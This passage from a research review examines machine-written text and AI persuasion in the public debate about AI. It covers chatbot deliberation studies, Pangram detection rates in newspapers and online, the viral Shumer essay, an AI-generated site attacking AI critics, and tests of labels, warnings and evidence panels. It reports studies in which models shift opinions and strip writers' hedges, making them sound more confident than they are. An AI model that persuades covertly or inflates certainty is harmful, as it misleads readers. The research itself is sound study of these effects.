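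Individual answers on the chatbot proposals changed by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.94 on the other proposals. These averages count movement in either direction, so they are not comparable to the half-point rise in Alexander's experiment. They also include the ordinary variation when people answer a question twice. The net shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls, for both the AI proposals and the others. People who had talked with a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern, so chatbot use alone doesn't explain the shifts.

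The models moved people in the same directions as a balanced discussion among citizens, which is evidence against the fear that models push users towards arbitrary or self-serving conclusions. There would be no particular reason to expect this if the models were pushing an agenda. Hewitt and colleagues gave the models almost no instructions, so the result reflects the models' ordinary behaviour better than results from experiments that tell a model to win an argument.

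On the AI proposals, the standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 in the human deliberation but rose by 0.10 after the conversations with models, though the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant. One possible cause is that models' replies match what people want to hear, while other citizens contradict them, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test this. If the same happened in debates about AI risk, models could strengthen the views of both worried and sceptical people without changing the public's average estimate.

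Participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 highly for being accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most of these qualities. Yet the models did not differ significantly in how they changed people's views. Like the music argument in the AI Impacts polls, this suggests that how compelling something feels is a poor guide to how much it persuades. It is also weak evidence against the idea that people are persuaded mostly by a pleasing manner, although the models may have differed in content as well as manner.

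A view that agrees with a deliberative poll can still be wrong, because experts choose the briefing material and even a well-informed group can be mistaken. The proposals about AI were mostly about what people want, such as whether chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default. None were about when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A model that helps people work out their preferences about chatbots could still mislead them about a forecast. Someone who asks a model to write an essay also usually chooses the side it will take, whereas the participants' discussion partners were free to take a different side.

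#### Agents that argue over safety budgets

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, came closer to the politics of AI risk by having people divide budgets among AI safety priorities. For AI and privacy, one of the topics, these included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. The 746 participants tried three procedures: arguing with four LLM agents themselves, having an agent interview them and argue on their behalf, and giving their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. Their policy views shifted significantly under all three, and more when they joined the discussion than when an agent represented them. Because there was no correct budget to compare against, the experiment can't show whether their views improved.

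Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions without any people, in which agents represented simulated citizens. They randomly assigned each agent a message length between 5 and 100 words and a style that relied more on logical argument or more on personal stories and emotional appeals. Another model drafted the group's budget and revised it during the discussion. The final budget was closer to the wishes of citizens whose agents wrote longer messages. Citizens whose agents argued more analytically gained no significant advantage.

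The reader in these discussions was a model, so the discussions are not evidence about how people respond to long or logical messages. An instruction to be analytical may also have changed a message's tone without improving its reasoning. But people who ask a model to summarise a debate about AI depend on how it weighs the contributions. If it favours longer contributions over better-reasoned ones, as the model drafting these budgets may have done, its summary will be biased.

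## Machine-written text in the public debate about AI

Experiments that give every participant a text can't show how often people come across machine-written arguments about AI in ordinary reading. Several groups have counted machine-written text in newspapers, on social media and across the web, mostly with Pangram, the detector that Abdulhai and colleagues used on peer reviews. None of these counts seems to cover only essays on AI timelines or AI risk, so anyone who wants to know how much of that debate is machine-written has to estimate it from figures for related writing.

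### Newspapers and their opinion pages

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram to check 186,507 articles published on the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, with some passages that looked human and others that looked machine-written. The combined share was 9.1% overall and 16.1% in science and technology, a category that probably contains most articles about AI but also covers subjects such as astronomy. It was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

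Opinion pages matter more to this debate than news pages because they carry most of the arguments newspapers print about what AI will do. In the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles that summer for AI use. Regular columnists had rates below 0.5%. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists used AI most.

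Among opinion pieces on science and technology, the share flagged for machine-written text reached 9.0% in 2025, up from 1.2% earlier. This is limited evidence about the AI debate, because science and technology pieces made up only 2% of the 44,803 opinion pieces that Russell and colleagues collected over three years. If the newspapers published them at a steady rate, the 9.0% represents about 18 articles.

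A 2026 count suggests guest writers still use AI fairly often. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) relays an analysis by the news site Semafor of 310 guest columns that the same three papers published over about a month. Pangram labelled 10 of them at least 80% AI and another 40 partly AI, which together make up 16% of the columns. The previous year's 4.5% included staff columnists, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how fast the share has grown.

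Newspapers seldom tell readers when an article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human ones. These error rates may not apply to the opinion pages, where 86.5% of the flagged pieces were mixed and had passed through an editor at a national paper.

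### How the detector works and what a flag means

Pangram's detector is itself a trained model. As Ronacher explains in *Interpreting Pangram* (2026), the company starts with texts that it knows people wrote, then has an LLM write a text on the same topic as each one. Since the two texts share a topic, the detector has to learn to separate them by style. The company also has the LLM edit parts of the human texts so that the detector learns to recognise mixed texts. The detector splits a long article into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into a label.

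Pangram says its detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts as AI-written and misses 0.34% of AI texts. Other tests found higher but still low false-alarm rates. Russell and colleagues cite an independent study that found a rate of 0.08%. They also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. Two members of their team work for Pangram, which could bias their results, but the check on old articles is reassuring.

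Whether a rate of 0.10% is low enough depends on how much of the collection really is machine-written. When few articles are, false alarms make up more of the flags:

share of flags that are false ≈ false alarm rate / share of articles flagged

all newspapers: 0.10 / 9.1 ≈ 1%

news articles in the three national papers: 0.10 / 0.7 ≈ 14%

False alarms hardly affect the overall figure of 9.1%, but perhaps one in seven of the flagged news articles in the national papers was written by a human.

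Verdicts on single texts are less reliable than these rates suggest. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), deBoer describes an essay of about 5,000 words that he wrote without AI. Pangram labelled a 300-word section of it 100% AI-written, but the whole essay 100% human. Pew Research Center found that two versions of Pangram agreed on 96% of webpages. Much of that agreement could occur by chance because most pages are human-written, and the versions' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. If both flagged about the same number of pages, each must have cleared more than a third of the pages the other flagged.

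*Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports a blogger's test of the AI detector Pangram on articles from the *Pan African Review*. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles published before 2024, but it flagged a far higher share of those from 2025 and 2026. This is evidence against a common complaint, made by a writer in the same magazine, that detectors mistake the careful English of African authors for AI.

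Even a correct flag doesn't show how the writer used AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*, reports that a Berkeley mathematics professor said she had used AI only to edit an opinion piece that Pangram flagged as partly AI-assisted. Ronacher notes that people who use an LLM as a writing assistant often find posts that feel like their own work labelled 100% AI. Others deny using AI at all. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, reports that Pangram attributed over 70% of a November 2026 essay on family and politics to AI. Its author, a psychotherapist, said he had not used AI for that essay or any other.

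A label that marks text as machine-written may not show whether the reasoning came from the writer or the model, which is a serious gap for the debate about AI. Two essays on extinction risk could get the same label even if one writer worked out every step and had a model smooth the sentences, while the other gave a model the conclusion and had it find the reasons.

### The web and social media

Estimates for the whole web vary with the method. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study, found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams took pages from the same public archive and used an open version of the detector Pangram. The estimates probably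 differ in part because Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors, including the AI text it misses, while the Pew team counted flagged pages. Language doesn't explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

Both figures include many pages older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite classified about half of new English-language articles as mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025.

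Much of this text may have few readers. Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, and on 11.6% of pages from the most heavily linked sites. Pangram tried to measure what people see by analysing roughly a million posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. The table, from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, gives the share of posts that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026.

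| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Another 23% of long-form articles on X were AI-assisted. The company sells AI detection, so it benefits if people think machine-written text is widespread. Its sample consists of people who chose to install a detector. Max Spero, its chief executive, thinks these people avoid AI text more than most, which would make the true figures higher. They may also follow different subjects and writers from other users, which could skew the figures either way.

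Reddit had far less machine-written text a few years earlier. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, using a method designed to flag only clear cases. Discussion communities had the lowest rates, and the monthly rate in the politics community peaked at 1.28% of longer comments. Flagged comments earned about as many votes as human ones, so readers either didn't recognise them or didn't mind.

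AI is a popular subject in places where machine-written text circulates. In *How much of HN is AI?*, the blogger lcamtuf examined the top five stories each day in February 2026 on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and found stories about LLMs on 25 of the 28 days. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter who disliked its labelling rule said they had written several of their widely read posts with substantial help from an LLM.

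If long-form writing about AI resembles other recent writing in the same places, somewhere between a tenth and a half of it is machine-written or machine-assisted. Even at a tenth, regular readers would see such text often. This share doesn't measure influence, however, since one essay that tens of millions of people see may affect opinion more than thousands of posts that hardly anyone opens.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

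Matt Shumer, who runs the AI writing company OthersideAI, posted an essay of nearly 5,000 words in February 2026. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid changed daily life, and warned that AI was about to do to other office work what it had done to his. Reported view counts rose from 33 million to over 60 million on X alone within days. Few arguments about AI timelines have reached so many people, though a view doesn't mean that someone read the essay or believed it.

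The table sets out the main claims in the abridged version that Fortune published, Shumer's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026).

| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| AI now does the technical part of Shumer's job | His own experience of describing an app, leaving for four hours and finding it finished and "usually perfect" |
| The debate about whether AI progress has stalled is over | His comparison of the best paid models with older and free ones |
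| Other work done on a screen will follow, in one to five years or less | Predictions by people who build AI, including one by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and the expectations of an unnamed law firm partner |
| Early users will have a large but temporary advantage | His view that most people are still ignoring AI, and the partner's daily use of it |

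Shumer's experience is evidence of what the models could do for him, but much weaker evidence of what they can do in law or accounting, where mistakes can be harder to spot than in an app that someone can open and test. The predictions come from people who know the technology well and also profit if others believe in it.

In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Gary Marcus, a critic of LLMs, objects that Shumer gives no data to show that AI can write whole complex apps without errors. Shumer's essay also cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, but doesn't mention that METR's criterion was success in half of attempts, or that the tasks were about coding. A reader who hears that a model can do a five-hour task will probably assume that it usually succeeds. Marcus adds that Shumer left out another METR study, in which programmers sometimes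 believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Others objected more to the essay's conclusions than to its facts. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and concluded that "almost nothing in the post is a lie", but complained that Shumer had taken real data and removed the caveats. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, thought the comparison with Covid failed because regulation, procurement and liability rules slow the spread of AI, while the virus spread regardless of institutions. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply also titled *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can do complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

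#### What the model contributed

Shumer told Business Insider that AI had helped him write the essay, according to an excerpt of the report in Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. He described the process in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026). He gave Anthropic's model Claude years of essays about AI, told it where he agreed and disagreed, talked through his thoughts aloud for an hour, and went back and forth with it for hours. Then he wrote a first draft himself and asked Claude for criticism and help with the wording.

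On this account, the opinions were Shumer's, but Claude had many chances to influence his choice of arguments before he started writing. Without the drafts, nobody can tell who left out the caveats that critics found missing. Shumer may have omitted them out of enthusiasm, or Claude may have cut them in an edit like the one that removed "perhaps" from a student's essay in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues.

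Shumer sounded less certain in interviews than in the essay. He told Business Insider that people deserve time to prepare "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening", and said on TBPN that AI won't argue cases in court for years. In the essay, he also concedes that the effects will take time to spread through the economy and lists courtroom work among the jobs that AI will replace more slowly. But he tells readers that "we're not making predictions", and someone who took that literally would put the chance far above 20%. Shumer used the 20% figure to argue for preparing, not as his own estimate, so it can't show how much the essay overstated his belief.

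#### Did AI's part discredit the essay?

Some readers thought Shumer had used AI to write his essay. The editor Jeffrey Bilbro, quoted in Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, dismissed it as "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest in hype. Pavón had "no doubt" that Shumer had used AI and also called the essay sloppy. But Marcus quoted a friend who noticed that Shumer had thanked three people for reviewing drafts, and who asked why he hadn't had the AI write the essay.

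Shumer drew the opposite conclusion and said AI's help proved his point. The essay's success is some evidence that a person working with a model can write prose people want to share. But people wrote hugely popular essays long before LLMs, and hours of joint work on one essay don't show that a model can do a lawyer's job.

AI's role in writing the essay doesn't refute it either. Marcus's point about METR's 50% criterion would be just as strong if Shumer had written every word by hand. Machine writing does give readers a reason to check the facts and ask whether the author holds the views in the text, but the facts may be correct and the views sincere. Bilbro and Pavón had other objections, so their reactions don't show that suspected AI prose was enough to make them reject the essay.

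The essay's reach also cannot show that its polish made people believe it. The Covid comparison, the advice about money and children, Shumer's existing followers and the subject could all have helped it spread, and some people shared it only to criticise it. Nobody showed similar readers a rougher version with the same claims, or asked readers what they believed before and after reading it.

Shumer's forecasts could still prove right despite the gaps in his evidence. Most of them can't be scored yet, since five years from the essay's publication is early 2031. Marcus himself agreed that the newest systems had recently become able to do more on their own. Todd scored earlier forecasts and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred, which is another reason to be cautious about dismissing Shumer's.

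### Who can admit to using AI

Reactions to machine-written prose seem to depend partly on who the author is. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller said that "of course" he had used AI to help draft a *Wall Street Journal* article criticising the US Treasury secretary. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) reports that readers in finance paid more attention to the criticism than to the style, and that some praised his use of AI. Earlier that month, the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann faced criticism for using AI to shorten a *Financial Times* column, and the newspaper added a note that its code prohibits AI in the writing process.

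These are two anecdotes, and both the authors and the papers' rules differed. But the *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended Druckenmiller's article partly on grounds of reputation. He said the question was whether an article reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the "standing and credibility to make it". Cui and colleagues saw employers on Freelancer.com turn to reputation in a similar way.

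People who write about AI policy face similar scrutiny. In September 2026 the investor David Sacks posted about Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" of AI development. According to Ronacher, readers ran the post through the AI detector Pangram within minutes, and it classified the post as entirely AI-generated. Sacks replied that AI detectors are bogus. Knowing who wrote the post would not settle whether AI companies should slow down.

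### A machine-written site that attacked AI's critics

Some machine-written text about AI argues against the technology's critics and regulators rather than hyping it or warning about it. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston investigated The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous site that called its work independent journalism. The site published 94 articles in under four months from late December 2025. Pangram labelled 69% of them fully AI-generated and 28% partly so. About 15% of the articles were about AI. These criticised states that regulate it and blamed journalists and campaigners for violence against OpenAI. One targeted John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, and named clients of his unrelated consulting business.

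Evidence beyond Pangram also supports machine authorship here. Johnston found a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" in the site's code, along with fields for instructions to an "AI interviewer". According to the site's records, the final round of corrections took a median of 44 seconds per article. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the operators published them anyway.

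Johnston argues that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, may have paid for the site, but the link is indirect. The president of a public relations firm shared the articles and appeared in them, and one of the firm's clients is connected to the fund. According to Obsolete, Leading the Future said it had not known of the platform and does not use it. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also distanced itself from the site, which has published nothing new since the story broke.

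Acutus had far less chance to influence readers than Shumer's essay did. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, so few people can have changed their minds because of it. It is also an imperfect counterpart to an essay about timelines, because its articles played down the case for regulating AI rather than the technology's abilities. No machine-assisted argument that AGI is far off seems to have drawn an audience like Shumer's. Sceptics may still be using AI to write, since these cases became public only when an author admitted using it or someone went looking for it.

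## Tests of remedies

Russell and colleagues found that newspapers seldom tell readers when AI helped to write an article, so an obvious remedy is to label machine-written text. But readers who become more suspicious may reject sound arguments because a model helped to write them, which is a mistake, just like accepting weak arguments because they read well. A remedy improves readers' judgment only if it lowers belief in bad arguments more than in good ones, and many tests of remedies don't measure this.

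### Disclosure labels

People believe headlines slightly less when a label says AI wrote them, whether or not the headlines are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed nearly 2,000 Americans headlines for 16 news stories, half of them true. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others saw ChatGPT's version. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 to 6, and the rest rated how likely they would be to share them. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points. The label also lowered ratings of headlines that people had written.

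Marking false headlines as false had a small effect, lowering their accuracy ratings by 0.58 points. By comparison, participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points above false ones.

Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written headlines for the same stories. The label therefore roughly cancelled this advantage. But ChatGPT wrote its headlines from the full articles and may have included different details, so the label may have offset more than the effect of polish.

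The label lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it didn't help people tell them apart. It could still make beliefs more accurate on average if people were already too trusting. Suppose readers think, on average, that the headlines in a set are 60% likely to be true. A small drop brings that average closer to the correct figure if half the headlines are true, but further from it if 70% are.

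In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. The label had no detectable effect when participants learned that AI had only improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article, or that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings only when participants learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they got no explanation. People seem to assume that an unexplained label means AI did all the work. If so, a researcher who works out an argument about AI risk and has a model tidy the prose would lose credibility under such a label, because readers would assume the argument was the model's too.

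#### Labels on whole arguments

Readers of a headline have little to judge except its source, so a label may matter less on a longer text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 test of this idea on 1,601 Americans. Each read a machine-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

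The arguments moved support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. The AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 2.0. The label may therefore have slightly reduced the arguments' effect, but probably by no more than about a fifth. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

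Several features of the experiment may have kept the label from making the arguments less persuasive. The researchers corrected the factual errors and chose policies on which few people had firm views. They also called the model an "expert", which may have offset any distrust of AI. Of the participants who saw no label, 31% already thought that AI had written the text.

Labelling an argument as AI-written can even make people more open to it. In Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), *Receptive to AI*, 2,116 people in four studies read messages opposing their views on subjects such as vaccination and gun control. Everyone in a study read the same words, attributed either to an AI model or to a human source. Depending on the study, the human source was another participant, an expert, a social media influencer or an advocacy group. People thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent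 on persuading them than the human sources, including the expert. They were also more receptive to the opposing view when it was attributed to AI rather than to the influencer or the advocacy group.

These studies mostly measured openness, and Lu and colleagues call their evidence of attitude change preliminary. Openness is also valuable only if the argument is sound. In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala says the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate", so the same effect could help misinformation spread.

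#### When a sound argument loses force

The clearest sign that people discount good arguments from AI comes from conversations about false beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debated it in writing with a chatbot. Some knew they were talking to AI. Others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, although the same model with the same instructions wrote all the replies.

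Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. In a control group it rose slightly. The AI label roughly halved the effect of a correction that most scientists would want people to accept. Participants also thought the AI was less neutral, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found.

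The experiment had no unlabelled version, so it can't show whether the AI label reduced the effect or the human label increased it. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more suspicious in general, so excluding them could have exaggerated the difference.

Other research is mixed. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. But in the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed they had faced an AI moved towards their opponent's view more than people who believed they had faced a human. The researchers asked about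 this belief after the debate, so being persuaded may have led people to believe their opponent was an AI, perhaps because losing to a machine is easier to admit.

| Study | What people saw | What the AI label was compared with | Result of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | No label | Slightly less belief |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | No label, or a human expert | No clear difference |
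| Lu and colleagues | Arguments against their own view | Another participant, an expert, an influencer or an advocacy group | More favourable view of the source, more openness |
| Ballot and colleagues | A debate about a conspiracy theory | A supposed human partner | Smaller fall in a false belief |

These results can all be right because the effect of a label depends on whom readers would otherwise imagine as the author. AI looks neutral next to an advocacy group, but may not next to a friendly student. The effect also depends on how much of the argument people read, because they can judge the reasons in a full case but have to rely on the source if they see only a headline.

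None of these experiments used arguments about AI. Readers might think that a model knows more than people do about what AI can do, or that its developer has an interest in what it says. So labeling an essay about AI timelines as machine-written could make readers more or less likely to believe it, and the existing results don't show which.

### Warnings and corrections

A warning can explain how a text might mislead, whereas a label only identifies who wrote it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning shown to people before they talked with a model about politics. The warning explained that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade. A control group had the same kind of conversation without the warning.

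In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which argued with either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced the model's influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that combined four opinion questions with a choice of which charity should get $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A longer version, which also revealed which side the model would argue, reduced it by 3.5 points, not significantly more than the shorter one.

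When Orchinik and Rand pooled all the results, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%), but the average reduction was only 2.1 points. The percentage can look more impressive because people moved much further on some topics than on others, and a small reduction in points is still a large percentage on a topic where few people changed their minds.

The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points more than in the control group. This is reassuring, because a warning that made people distrust every chatbot could do more harm than good. But people may still have rejected good arguments along with bad ones. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they couldn't measure whether the warning improved people's opinions.

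A warning that halves every change of opinion helps readers who would have been swayed too far, but harms those who would have judged the evidence correctly. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI has a 10% chance of being true, and an essay's evidence justifies raising this to 14%. If the essay's polish would have raised the reader's estimate to 20%, the warning limits it to 15%, which is nearly right. If the reader would have moved to 14% without the warning, it limits them to 12%, and they undervalue the evidence.

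The warning was also accurate in these experiments, because the researchers had told the model to persuade. It would be less fair on an essay by someone who used a model only to improve their prose, since readers might wrongly suspect a hidden motive.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), an article written by ChatGPT influenced participants about equally whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human author. The article made a one-sided case that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Participants read it under one of the two names, then rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject.

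Some participants first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI models can reproduce human biases and invent information. The passage reduced their trust in AI in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's disclaimer, that it can make mistakes and people should check important information, had no detectable effect on either. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

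Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced persuasion without reducing general trust in AI, while Spearing and colleagues' warnings reduced trust but not persuasion. The content of the warnings may explain the difference. Someone who knows that a model may leave out the other side can ask what is missing from the argument, but someone who knows only that models make errors can't tell which sentences are wrong and may go on believing an article that looks reasonable. However, one study used live conversations and the other an article, which could also explain the difference.

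In a second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, correcting the misinformation after people had read it reduced its influence, but eliminated it only when combined with the earlier warning. This is consistent with Costello and colleagues' finding that rebuttals worked on people whom a model had misled about conspiracy theories. But correction requires someone to find the errors in each text and reach its readers.

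### Showing the evidence

Telling readers how well sources support a text may be more useful than telling them who wrote it. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a panel that sits beside the text, lists the sources, and shows how many claims a system has verified (for example, five out of five).

In a test of the new panel, 81 people read short summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were true, while others contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, in the same scholarly style. Each person read one summary with no notice, one with an AI label and one with the new panel, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10.

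| Notice | True summaries | Fabricated summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 6.70 | 5.04 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | +4.15 |

Without a notice, people rated the fabricated summaries slightly higher than the true ones, though the difference could be due to chance. One participant judged accuracy by how the text was "worded and flowed", which is close to the central worry about machine-written prose.

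The study is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because it paired different notices with different topics. The only true summary shown without a notice was about quantum computing, and the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha. People may find claims about quantum computing harder to believe. If the three groups were equal in size, only 27 people rated that true summary.

The topics also make the results for the AI label hard to interpret. People rated the true summaries with the label higher than the one without it, which doesn't fit the idea that labels make people distrust accurate text. But the labelled summaries were about silk and matcha, so the difference in ratings may be due entirely to topic.

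The panel produced such a large difference partly because it was always right. The researchers gave every true summary a high score and every fabricated one a score near zero, instead of using their automatic system. The result shows that people will rely on a good signal if they have one, but not that anyone can produce such a signal.

#### How the real score works

The automatic system first has a model split a text into separate claims, then searches the web for each. It gives every source it finds a reputation, from 0.1 for sites such as Reddit to 1 for government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets. It multiplies this by the cube of the match, which is the share of the claim's key terms that appear in the search result. The cube means that a source matching half of the terms counts for only an eighth as much as one matching all of them. The sum over a claim's sources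 is the support for that claim:

support = sum of (reputation × match³)

score = (1 − P) × tanh[(sum of support^1.2 over all claims) / 5]

The function tanh levels off at 1, so extra evidence matters less and less. To find P, the system has the model answer the same question five times and calculates the share of answer pairs that contradict each other. A model that often contradicts itself therefore gets a low score even if the search finds plenty of sources.

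Suppose a text makes five claims, each claim has one fully matching source with a reputation of 1, and the five answers agree. The score is tanh(1), or 0.76, which is above the 0.7 that Zhang and colleagues treat as high. If the sources match only half of the key terms, the score falls to 0.08.

If the text makes ten claims with the same support for each, the score rises to tanh(2), or 0.96. Zhang and colleagues call the score "provenance density", but the formula doesn't divide by the number of claims or the length of the text. It could therefore give high scores to the long lists of facts that made models persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

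Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 200 answers by a model, 41 of which another model judged false. A randomly chosen true answer scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 53.5% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The web evidence alone did no better than chance. The contradiction check alone did a little better, at 60%.

Most of the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions. These are hard for a system that counts supporting pages, because many websites repeat them, but they are also what readers most need help with.

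The two results together suggest how little the current system would help. Suppose it showed only a high or a low score, and that readers rated every text with a high score 8.08 and every text with a low score 3.93. For a two-way signal, 53.5% means that true texts get a high score only 7 percentage points more often than false ones:

2 × 0.535 − 1 = 0.07

0.07 × 4.15 ≈ 0.3

The difference between true and fabricated summaries would shrink from 4.15 points to about 0.3. Some readers would also become more confident in false texts, because the panel would show them as verified by a system. Zhang and colleagues did not test how people react when the panel is wrong.

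Even an accurate panel would help less with arguments about AI timelines. It could confirm that METR had measured the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but might not reveal that an essay had left out the 50% success rate used in that measurement. Zhang and colleagues also warn that new ideas would get low scores because few pages support them yet, and much writing about future AI consists of new ideas.

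### Forum rules

Forums can change which machine-written arguments get published and how readers see them. LessWrong and the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss AI risk and other subjects, both adopted new rules in 2026.

#### Posts as testimony

LessWrong began with a 2025 policy that barred new writers from using AI text. Established writers could use it if they verified and vouched for everything they posted, spent at least a minute on every 50 words, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, the style condition amounted to a ban on AI text, which moderators enforced on new users but only sometimes on established ones.

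The March 2026 policy lets writers publish any amount of machine-written text in a marked block that names the model. An automatic detector now also checks posts by established users, and the site rejects posts whose text outside these blocks scores too high.

The main reason for the rule is that a post is its author's testimony. When someone writes that they are confident in a claim, readers learn about that person's mind as well as the claim. If a model supplied the sentence, the author may not be confident. LessWrong's announcement describes a hypothetical author who realizes, when a reader asks why they are so sure of something, that they aren't.

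Röttger and colleagues found that models made writers sound more confident than the writers said they were. Readers need an AI researcher's original hedges, such as "perhaps", to judge how seriously the researcher takes the risk of extinction.

But testimony matters more for some arguments than for others. Readers who rely on an author's judgment about when AGI will arrive need to know that the judgment is the author's. A calculation that anyone can check, though, is just as good whoever wrote the sentences. One commenter similarly argued that it matters whether claims match reality, not who made them.

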